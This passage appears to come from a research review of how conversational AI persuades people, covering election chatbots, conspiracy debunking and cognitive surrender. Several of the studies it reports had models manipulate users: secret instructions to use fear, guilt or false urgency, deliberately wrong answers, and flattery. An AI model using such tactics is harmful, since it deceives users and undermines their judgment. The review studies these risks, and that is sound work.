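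Expertise appears more useful when some answers are wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who gave the agent more of the work finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

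This fits the idea that expertise protects people mainly by exposing errors, but 20 people are too few to establish it.

### Doctors and estate agents

Doctors usually face questions that have a right answer, though they may not learn it for months. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms examined cases with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Perhaps they were reassured when the software left an area unmarked, and so examined it less closely.

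The result suggests that we shouldn't assume the best doctors are the least likely to be misled by bad advice, but it comes from only six readers. If the researchers identified them by their scores without the software, some had probably been lucky in that round and would have scored lower in another round anyway. The software also gave readers a cue without any arguments, so the study cannot show how doctors would respond to a chatbot that explains why a shadow on the image is harmless.

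The Transmitter also describes an experiment that resembles the Anthropic trial more closely, although it did not involve AI. Researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices and asked them to value the homes. The agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, but the asking price influenced their valuations as much as it did undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgment.

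A home has a range of reasonable prices, and there is more than one reasonable way to measure a farm's productivity. So the professionals in both studies could justify a number or a choice that someone else had suggested. Experience may make such justifications easier to produce, and so make it harder for experts to notice when others have influenced them.

### Political knowledge

Political questions often have several defensible answers too, but people are more likely to have taken a side before the conversation starts. Jones and colleagues say their results may not carry over to subjects like politics and ethics, where people's views are part of their identity. A voter may be 95 percent sure that a tax cut will pay for itself because her party says so. Her confidence could make her hard to persuade even if she knows nothing that would help her judge the AI's argument. The truth advantage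 at high confidence might then be smaller than 17 points, because confident people would resist about equally whether they were right or wrong.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller applied McGuire's two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, to political knowledge. People who know little about politics rarely come across a new argument, and people who know a lot have the background to reject one that conflicts with their outlook, so people in the middle are often the easiest to persuade.

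Zaller was writing about news and campaigns, which uninformed people can ignore or fail to follow. If a chatbot rephrases an argument until the least informed people understand it, they could become easier to persuade than people with moderate knowledge. Testing this would require quizzing people on political facts before the conversation, instead of relying on their own ratings of how much they know.

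## Does it matter how much the user cares about the subject?

A voter who is certain that her party is right about taxes probably also cares about the subject and has heard most of the arguments before. She may be hard to persuade because she cares, because her attitude is strong, or because an AI can tell her little that is new. These usually occur together, so finding that committed voters are hard to persuade does not show which one is the cause.

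The classic experiments suggest that people should respond more to the quality of arguments when a decision will affect them, as students did when a new exam might apply to them. They also suggest that people should resist persuasion when their values are at stake, whether the arguments are strong or weak. Three large studies of conversational AI are relevant to these predictions, but none of them experimentally varied how much people cared about the subject.

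### Presidential candidates and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them, and then rated their preference again. The chatbots used several models, including GPT-4o, in the United States; GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada; and GPT and DeepSeek models in Poland.

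The researchers also tested a less familiar choice, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The table shows how far apart people ended up after talking with chatbots that argued opposite sides. The Canadian and Polish rows cover only people whose chatbot had the standard instructions, and the Massachusetts row covers only people without strong views on the measure.

| Choice | People | Gap (points) |
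|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump (United States) | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Carney or Poilievre (Canada) | 766 | 10.0 |
| Trzaskowski or Nawrocki (Poland) | 523 | 9.9 |
| Legalizing psychedelics (Massachusetts) | 193 | 22.7 |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots that pushed people in opposite directions, so a single chatbot moved people about half as far, or about 5 points in Canada and Poland.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effect was small because people had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The large effect on the Massachusetts ballot measure fits this explanation. But Americans' attitudes toward the candidates also seem to have been more settled. The researchers' statistical model, based mostly on people's initial preferences, accounted for 94 percent of the variation in final preferences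 in the United States, compared with about 79 percent in Canada and Poland. The countries also differ in their party systems and how polarized their voters are. The Massachusetts figure is not quite comparable with the others, because it leaves out the people who should have been hardest to persuade.

The researchers separately tested strong opponents and strong supporters of the measure, assigning each person either to a chatbot that argued against their view or to a control group. The chatbot moved the 99 strong opponents 14.8 points toward the measure and the 209 strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. These effects differ by about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the two groups may not have differed in susceptibility.

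Strong opponents of the measure therefore moved much further than Americans who opposed a presidential candidate. This is some of the best evidence that familiarity matters apart from attitude strength, but only if an extreme rating means the same thing in both cases. Someone who rates a psychedelics measure 5 out of 100 may be giving a first reaction, while someone who rates a candidate that low may have built up reasons over years.

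### Supporters and opponents

Each chatbot mostly changed the preferences of people who opposed its candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*), and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than 2 points toward Trump (Smithsonian magazine, *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*). The pattern was similar in the British experiments published in *Science*, where the most persuasive combination of methods would move people who initially disagreed an estimated 26 points, about 10 more than the average (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

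This looks like the opposite of what we would expect if people resisted attacks on their own side, but supporters had less room to move toward their candidate. A supporter who starts at 95 can move only 5 points further, while an opponent has most of the scale ahead of him. Some opponents may also have moved without being persuaded, because people who give an extreme rating often give a slightly milder one the second time. The election experiments had no neutral conversation to measure this drift. In Poland, for example, Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points away from him after a chatbot argued for him without facts. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot, but some of it could be drift. The gaps in the table do not have this problem, because drift should affect both chatbots' groups equally.

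Supporters in the United States, by contrast, rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote after talking with a chatbot on their own side. The increase was larger among those who had not already been certain to vote. This may explain why the chatbots increased their candidate's share of intended votes by similar amounts among supporters and opponents.

### Did politically involved people resist?

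*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the published replies to the article's referees, reports that the chatbots consistently had smaller effects on people who were more involved in politics, though the effects were still statistically clear among highly involved people. This partly supports the prediction that people resist when their values are at stake. But the researchers measured political involvement rather than assigning it, and politically involved people have usually heard more of the arguments and formed firmer attitudes, which could also explain the smaller effects.

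The design may also have understated the importance of involvement. Each conversation focused on the policy or personal quality that the participant had chosen as most important to them, so nobody discussed a subject they considered trivial. The American researchers randomized whether the conversation concerned policy or character, and the gap between the chatbots was about 3.8 points for policy and 2 points for character. That comparison doesn't isolate involvement, because the chatbots may have had better evidence about policy.

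Another comparison, in Canada and Poland, comes closer to testing whether people with a stake respond to argument quality. Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts, evidence or reasoning, and the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. They argue that this contradicts theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people disregard facts that conflict with their political loyalties.

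The result does show that many voters don't completely disregard such facts. But the elaboration likelihood model predicts, more specifically, that removing the evidence should matter more to people with more at stake. The researchers' analysis of who was easiest to persuade could not test this, because it used conversations in which the chatbot could use facts. The result is also compatible with people being impressed by the number of facts.

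### Conspiracy beliefs that people consider important

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether caring about a subject makes people immune to evidence. Many psychologists have argued that these theories satisfy a need for certainty, control or a sense of being special, and so give believers a reason to reject any rebuttal.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then tried to refute that evidence over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. The control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

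Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and in the first of the two studies it was still that much lower two months later. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the overall reduction remained about 20 percent. The table gives figures from the original analysis.

| Participants | Reduction in belief compared with control (points) |
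|---|---|
| Everyone, first study | 16.8 |
| Everyone, second study | 12.3 |
| People who gave their theory the highest importance rating | 5.8 |
| The tenth of people most inclined to believe conspiracy theories generally | 9.1 |
| People who believed a theory about fraud in the 2020 US election | 10.6 |
| People who believed a theory about COVID-19 | 11.8 |

Participants rated how much their conspiracy theory mattered to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world, which is close to what psychologists mean by involvement based on values. As the psychological theory predicts, people who considered their conspiracy theory more important changed less. But even those who gave the highest rating moved by an estimated 5.8 points, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 11.4. Using a second statistical method, the researchers estimated a typical effect of 9.7 points among people who called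 their theory "extremely important". Taking importance into account improved the researchers' predictions only slightly, explaining another 0.3 percent of the variation.

The strength of the initial belief, by contrast, had a U-shaped relationship with persuasion, so stronger believers were not steadily harder to persuade. But all participants started above the midpoint of the scale, so these results only compare moderate believers with firm ones.

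These believers moved more than twice as far as the average Canadian or Polish voter, and much further than the average American voter. That is surprising if familiarity with a subject protects people from persuasion, because believers often know a great deal about their theory. But a chatbot's arguments can still be new to them, because they may never have heard a detailed answer to the evidence that convinced them. A general article about the moon landing may not address the photograph that a reader finds suspicious, but a chatbot can discuss it as soon as he mentions it.

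Part of the contrast with the elections may also come from comparing a factual belief with an overall attitude. A single fact can refute a claim about what happened, but a voter can accept that her candidate was wrong about unemployment and still prefer him.

Some of these beliefs are closely tied to identity or prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a follow-up experiment in which AI conversations also reduced belief in theories that have long encouraged hostility toward Jews.

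### How the resisters argued back

The averages include people who did not change their minds. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes an analysis of the published conversations from the 2024 experiment. The analysis combined statistical modeling with a close reading of participants' messages, and found that resistance was central to how the most invested participants took part.

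Some of these participants criticized the chatbot as naive or gullible. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another objected that it took whatever anyone told it as the truth, and a third did not accept official government sources as proof of openness.

In the elaboration likelihood model, this could be biased elaboration. These people were answering the chatbot, and sometimes their objection was relevant, since evidence from a government agency proves little to someone who thinks the agency is part of the plot. But they could raise the same objection to almost any evidence the chatbot offered, which may be why more facts persuade some committed believers so little.

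The transcripts cannot show that distrust of the chatbot caused the resistance. A person who has already decided not to change his mind may call the chatbot gullible just to have a reply. Wardle and colleagues also warn that arguing with resistant people might strengthen their beliefs. If this happens, it is not the typical result, because belief still fell on average even among people who considered their theory extremely important.

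### Policies, investments and supplements

Google DeepMind researchers compared three topics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two dietary supplements. The policies were real proposals, but the researchers invented the funds and supplements.

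About two-thirds of the participants then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one option. In half of these conversations, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, and in the other half it was told to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone. The remaining participants read cards that also favored one option. The researchers recorded whether people strengthened their initial opinion or changed sides, and whether they would act on their final opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

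The AI had its clearest advantage over the cards in finance, where both versions strengthened more people's opinions, changed more people's minds and led more people to invest their bonus. On public policy, both versions did better than the cards at changing opinions and collecting petition signatures, but not clearly better at raising donations. On health, only the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the cards did, and the other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen an opinion.

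Novelty alone cannot explain this pattern. Nobody had an existing opinion about the invented funds or the invented supplements, yet the AI did well with the funds and poorly with the supplements. Involvement might explain it, since participants in the health experiments chose between sleep, digestion and inflammation, while those in the policy experiments were given a topic. People may have been more careful about their own bodies than about imaginary money.

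But other differences between the experiments could explain the weaker result on health, even if people cared equally about all three subjects. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so the AI was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found Gemini 3 Pro more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

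### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed from those in the United States and the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, Indians were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, even though fewer strengthened their opinions. Americans and Britons differed from each other less often.

These comparisons do not show that people in one country are more susceptible to AI than people in another. The researchers compared how often people in each country changed their opinions or agreed to act, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards. If Indian participants are more willing to sign petitions in general, they will also sign more after talking with an AI. The policies, funds and payments also varied between countries.

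The results show that an opinion scale can be a poor guide to behavior. Measuring only whether opinions became stronger would have missed the Indian participants' greater willingness to act. For someone trying to prevent financial or medical harm, what people do after a conversation matters more than how strongly they agree.

### More manipulation, but not more success

In the policy experiments, the researchers used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. They found at least one in 30.3 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's responses when it was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8 percent when it was not. But the instruction made no clear difference to how often the model changed opinions or obtained commitments on policy.

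This result is fairly strong because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random. It suggests that on these subjects, adding manipulative tactics to a one-sided case makes little difference to how well it persuades. The tactics may have taken up space the model could have used for facts, which worked better than other strategies in the *Science* experiments. It may also be that some tactics help and others backfire.

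The researchers found some evidence for the second explanation. People changed their opinions less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where the model disparaged a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. Neither kind of tactic was clearly related to what people agreed to do. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because people kept disagreeing.

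However, the manipulative version strengthened more people's financial opinions than the other version did, and it changed more people's minds about supplements. The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so they could not tell whether using more of them explained these results. Counting manipulative phrases can therefore show that a model is treating people badly, but it does not reliably show which users the model is influencing.

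### What the studies varied

These studies randomized what the AI argued or how it argued, but not people's involvement or the strength of their existing attitudes. Of the studies in the table, only the 1981 exam experiment assigned involvement at random.

| Study | Assigned at random | Measured or chosen by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Exam experiment (1981) | Personal stake, argument quality, source | Attitude toward the exam |
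| Lin and colleagues | Side, policy or character, use of facts | Political involvement, initial preference, most important issue |
| Costello and colleagues | Debunking or unrelated conversation | Importance and strength of belief |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | AI or cards, manipulative instructions | Initial opinion, health topic |

To vary involvement in an experiment with AI, researchers could tell some voters that a similar ballot measure might take effect in their own state next year, and tell others that it might take effect only in a distant state. A chatbot would then give them strong or weak arguments for it. Researchers could vary novelty by having half of the voters read the main arguments on both sides a week earlier. They could not assign people strong attitudes, but they could measure attitude strength better by asking how certain people are and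 how long they have held their view, instead of relying on how extreme their rating is.

The best way to protect people would depend on whether novelty or low involvement makes them susceptible. If it's novelty, showing them the opposing arguments before a conversation should help, even if they don't care much about the subject. If it's low involvement, reminding them of what they have to lose might help more. But the theory predicts that such a reminder would protect them mainly from weak arguments, and could make a strong case built on false evidence more persuasive.

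## How do users' beliefs about AI change its influence?

A user who knows little about a ballot measure may still have firm beliefs about the chatbot explaining it. She may think that it has read everything, that it is neutral, or that nothing she types will change its position. In the elaboration likelihood model, these beliefs can work like a speaker's credibility. They can serve as a cue that she uses to judge the message without much thought, or they can affect how closely and fairly she examines the arguments.

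Trust may not always make AI more persuasive, because a suspicious user who examines a strong argument may be more convinced than a trusting user who skims it.

### Trust before and after the conversation

In the Italian Talk2AI project, trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said a conversation had changed their opinion. But participants rated their trust before each weekly conversation, so from the second week on, their ratings may partly reflect how convincing they had found earlier conversations. In Anthropic's small trial with Claude Opus 4.8, trust in AI did not reliably predict which analysts followed the agent.

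In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had believers in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Among the 185 people who knew they were talking with an AI, those who relied more on general ideas about machines when judging it changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.33). The researchers asked about these ideas only after the conversation, and they note that some people may have judged the chatbot harshly because it had argued against them.

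People's guesses about who they are talking to raise the same problem. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a debate experiment in which about 75 percent of GPT-4's opponents recognized it as an AI. People who thought they were debating an AI changed their opinions more, perhaps because a machine seems less threatening. But they may also have decided that their opponent was an AI because they were losing the argument. Jones and colleagues found the opposite pattern with GPT-5, which persuaded 89 percent of the people who took it for a human and 69 percent of those who did not, but only nine people took it for a human.

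Researchers have to vary trust at random to learn whether it causes persuasion. They can do this by changing who people think they are talking to, or how often the AI is right.

### The same words with a different label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label.

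The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. The effect was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, with a plausible range from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The messages moved older participants an estimated 3.1 points less with the AI label than with the human one, but this result was barely significant after the researchers corrected for having tested five traits.

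A large penalty for AI authorship therefore looks unlikely, at least for a supposedly expert AI in 2024, when the researchers collected their data. People do often say they prefer human writing. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study in which people rated AI-written messages promoting vaccination above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when they did not know the source, but preferred the CDC's when they did. But people can rate a message lower because of its author and still be persuaded by it.

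Labels have had less consistent effects in conversations. In an experiment reported in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), GPT-4o tried to correct people's false political beliefs. The researchers told participants that they were talking with ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Participants changed their beliefs more if they thought the partner was an expert, but not if they thought it was ChatGPT. In another experiment, covered in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracies whether or not they recognized it as an AI.

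Ballot and colleagues found that labeling the chatbot as an AI made it less persuasive. They had expected the label to help because they thought people would worry less about losing face in front of a machine. Confidence in the COVID-19 theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew their partner was an AI, and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. Among people who thought they were talking with a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, it fell by 5.9 points more than among those who knew they were talking with an AI. This group also rated their partner as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom.

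The gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group, about a third of it, for doubting that their partner was human. Nobody in the AI-label group could be excluded for that reason. The excluded people had similar initial beliefs to those who remained, but people who doubt what a researcher tells them may also be harder to persuade. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the whole human-label group's average confidence would have fallen by about 8.7 points, exceeding the AI-label group's drop by less than 2 points.

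Other researchers have found an advantage for the AI label, though on a different measure. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments in which Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people a message arguing against their position on a policy. When people thought an AI had written the message, they were more open to the opposing view, more willing to share the message and look for more information, and less hostile toward the other side. They saw AI as better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. However, these responses do not necessarily mean that people changed their minds.

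Lu's participants thought AI was less biased than a person, while Ballot's thought it was less neutral than one. Ballot and colleagues suggest that bad experiences and news coverage have made people warier of chatbots, especially on health. The studies differ in too many ways to confirm this, but if it is right, the same label can make an AI more persuasive in one year and less persuasive in another.

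The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a label will matter less to people who are weighing strong arguments. Research by Ji and Zhang, summarized in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, gives this some support. They found that an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly made up for it. Ballot and colleagues suggest instead that people who care about a subject may treat the source as further evidence, in which case a label could matter more to careful thinkers.

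Experiments that compare bots with real human partners cannot isolate the effect of the AI label. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) told 200 Hebrew speakers in advance whether they would deal with a person or a GPT-4 bot. After a live discussion, people changed 19.2 percent of their answers if their partner was the bot and 23.6 percent if it was a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the bot and the human partners wrote different things, so better arguments from the bot could have offset any distrust of it.

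An AI can influence people even when they don't know it is an AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which 50 people made perceptual judgments alongside a biased AI that they believed was another participant. Their own rate of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5 to 55.3 percent.

### Why people argue less with an AI

People may also believe that an AI cannot change its mind. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking with an AI, and others thought they were talking with another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to move participants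 toward the opposite of their initial view.

People who thought their partner was an AI argued less and were persuaded more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however," and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Tomaino reports that many of them thought an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was effectively hard-coded. He proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind, and so see little point in arguing with a partner whose mind seems fixed. Each rebuttal makes a person think of another reason for the view they already hold, so people who don't argue don't reinforce their views in this way.

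Three changes to the experiments reduced or removed the AI's advantage, as this explanation predicts:

- telling participants that the AI could be persuaded
- giving participants the goal of persuading their partner
- replacing the conversation with a one-way message that they could not answer

The last result fits what Gallegos and colleagues found, since their participants read a single message and had nobody to argue with.

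The other conversation experiments fit less well. Neither Goel's nor the one on conspiracy theories in general found that an AI label helped. Ballot and colleagues found no clear difference in how much people argued back, though people seem to have argued slightly more with the AI. The subject may explain this. Few people care much about when they exercise, but someone who believes in a COVID-19 conspiracy may argue with anyone who denies it. Ballot's participants were also in what the researchers called a debate, so they may have been trying to persuade their partner. Researchers could test whether the subject matters by using both labels with both kinds of subject.

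If people do argue less with an AI, weak arguments should benefit most, as they do when people are distracted.

The belief that AI is stubborn is partly right. According to MIT Sloan, Boston Consulting Group consultants who challenged a language model found that it defended its suggestions more strongly the harder they pushed. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the models had instructions to defend an assigned answer. They gave it up in 11 percent of conversations when it was false and the participant initially disagreed, but in only 1 of 1,467 when it was true. All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations.

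Arguing with GPT-4.5 sometimes worked, mostly when the model was wrong. According to Tomaino, arguing can protect people even if the AI never concedes, because it reminds them of their own reasons. It would also protect a mistaken belief from a good correction.

### Learning that an AI is wrong

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that AI can persuade people because they give it the benefit of the doubt, and that models will lose this trust if they start spreading lies. Jones and colleagues tested a similar idea in their third experiment. The AI was right in either all or none of the first four conversations, and only some students learned the correct answers. In the last conversation, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student was confident about.

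The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer. The lower rows cover students who got only a one-line hint with the AI's answer.

| | AI had been right every time | AI had been wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
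| Hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount an AI that was always wrong. Students who did not see them followed it about as often as they followed an AI that was always right; the difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. In the second experiment, students never saw the correct answers, and the result was similar for questions they were unsure about. GPT-4.5 persuaded 90 percent of them after being right four times and 89 percent after being wrong four times.

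This is better evidence that trust affects persuasion than a correlation with questionnaire answers, because the students who learned that the AI was unreliable were chosen at random. It also shows a limit to Stafford's argument, since an AI that misleads people loses their trust only if they find out.

Students who did not see the answers were still more likely to reject false answers than true ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when GPT-4.5 disagreed with them, it persuaded them of 81 percent of its true answers and only 48 percent of its false ones. But rejecting several of its answers did not make them more skeptical of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

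In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, people who had kept a correct answer despite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice followed its later advice less often. Unlike the students, the quiz participants earned money for correct answers, so they may have been more attentive to Claude's mistakes.

Even seeing the correct answers did not always protect people. In the first experiment, which ended with a question the student was unsure about, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of students. Those students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. People can evidently distrust an advisor and still follow its advice when they have no better idea, so surveys of trust may underestimate how much an AI can influence them.

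The students were also unsure why the AI had been wrong. They gave similar ratings to the possibilities that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Someone who mistakes deliberate manipulation for error may keep using the system for other questions.

### Does a bad record make people think harder?

If suspicion makes people examine arguments more closely, a bad record should reduce an AI's influence more when it defends false answers than when it defends true ones. Jones and colleagues predicted this for their first experiment but did not find it. Changes in people's confidence suggested that the AI that had always been wrong lost more influence, compared with the one that had always been right, when defending true answers.

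Students may just have used the advisor's record as a cue, following an advisor that had been right and ignoring one that had been wrong. A good record also made the hints more persuasive, even though they contained no arguments to examine, which supports this reading. Relying on the record takes little thought about the question itself, but it is sensible when someone cannot work out the answer.

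A record of correct answers increased GPT-5's influence more than it increased human advisors' influence. In the fourth experiment, where all participants saw the correct answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of people after being right every time and 55 percent after being right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51 and 45 percent, respectively. This may be because people expect a machine to be more consistent than a person. The human advisors also often explained correct answers badly, so they may have received less credit for being right.

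The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Trust clearly started high, since GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, compared with 50 percent for human advisors. It is less certain that trust is not gained. The planned comparison found no clear increase from the first conversation to the last, but the AI was defending the truth more often in the first, which made persuasion easier. When the researchers compared conversations in which it was equally likely to be defending the truth, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74 to 90 percent, while a mixed record lowered it to 55 percent. The increase was barely statistically significant, but these figures suggest that people gained nearly as much trust as they lost.

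### Flattery

An AI may also seem friendly, for example by complimenting the user. A compliment can be a cue to agree, because people may agree with someone they like, and it can also make disagreement feel less threatening. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study of 33 people in which GPT-4 agreed with participants more often than human persuaders did and used more pleasantries. But GPT-4 also made more arguments, wrote about four times as many sentences and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, so its friendliness may have had little to do with its success.

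Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics, including flattery, in each of their much larger set of conversations. When the AI disagreed with someone, the odds that it persuaded them were 1.55 times as high if it used flattery. If it would otherwise persuade 70 percent of people, flattery would raise that to about 78 percent.

This does not prove that flattery works, because an AI may compliment people for starting to agree with it. Similarly, the odds of success were only 0.39 times as high in conversations that contained phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but...", probably because the AI used these phrases more with people who were resisting. The association disappeared when the researchers accounted for other tactics and for how much people argued.

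The association with flattery persisted, and it was stronger when the researchers considered only the AI's first message, before it could respond to a change of mind. The odds ratio was 2.49 after they adjusted for the length of the participant's opening message, whether it asked a question, and whether it challenged or disagreed with the AI. That would raise a success rate of 70 percent to about 85 percent. But participants who open in a friendly or hesitant way may both receive more compliments and be easier to persuade, and these adjustments would not fully capture that.

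To find out whether flattery causes persuasion, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive the same arguments with or without it. If flattery is a cue, it should help most when the arguments are weak or the listener is not thinking about them. The effect of a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear, agreeing with users is a separate question, because agreement can make people surer of what they already think but gives them no reason to change sides.

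An AI does not need flattery to persuade people. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered users in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5, and still persuaded most of the people who disagreed with it.

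## In which situations do users stop checking what an AI says?

Whether people check an AI's answer may depend on whether they have the time, the attention and a reason to, as well as on how much they trust AI. In the elaboration likelihood model, these circumstances matter because they change how able and motivated people are to think. Researchers have tested how deadlines, money and feedback affect people who use AI. They have also studied shopping, writing and advice, where people may not realize that an AI is trying to influence them.

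### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with handing over part of a task while still judging the result, as people do with a calculator.

In the experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. Participants with access to GPT-4o could consult it whenever they wanted. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

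In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46 percent of the problems. People with access to GPT-4o solved 71 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when it was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time. Access to GPT-4o also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

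The 80 percent figure overstates GPT-4o's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. People consulted GPT-4o on only 53 percent of the problems that it got wrong. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points on the problems where they consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.53).

People may find it especially hard to notice an AI's errors when it confirms their hunch. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

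Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers and did not observe how much those people thought. This limitation is common, and several of the earlier experiments on wrong AI advice listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) measured only whether people relied on the advice, not whether they doubted or checked it. In these data, someone who copies a wrong answer looks the same as someone who thinks hard about it and is still convinced.

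### Deadlines, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. The table shows how well people did without AI and how often they followed GPT-4o's wrong answers after consulting it.

| Condition | Solved without AI | Followed wrong answers |
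|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 47% | 75% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 33% | 72% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42% | 80% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64% | 58% |

The deadline made people worse at the problems but no more likely to follow wrong answers. This is a little surprising, because the model predicts that people who can't think a problem through will rely more on cues. Some may have run out of time before they could enter the AI's answer. People under the deadline also followed GPT-4o's right answers less often (67 percent compared with 80 percent), even though they had no obvious reason to distrust them.

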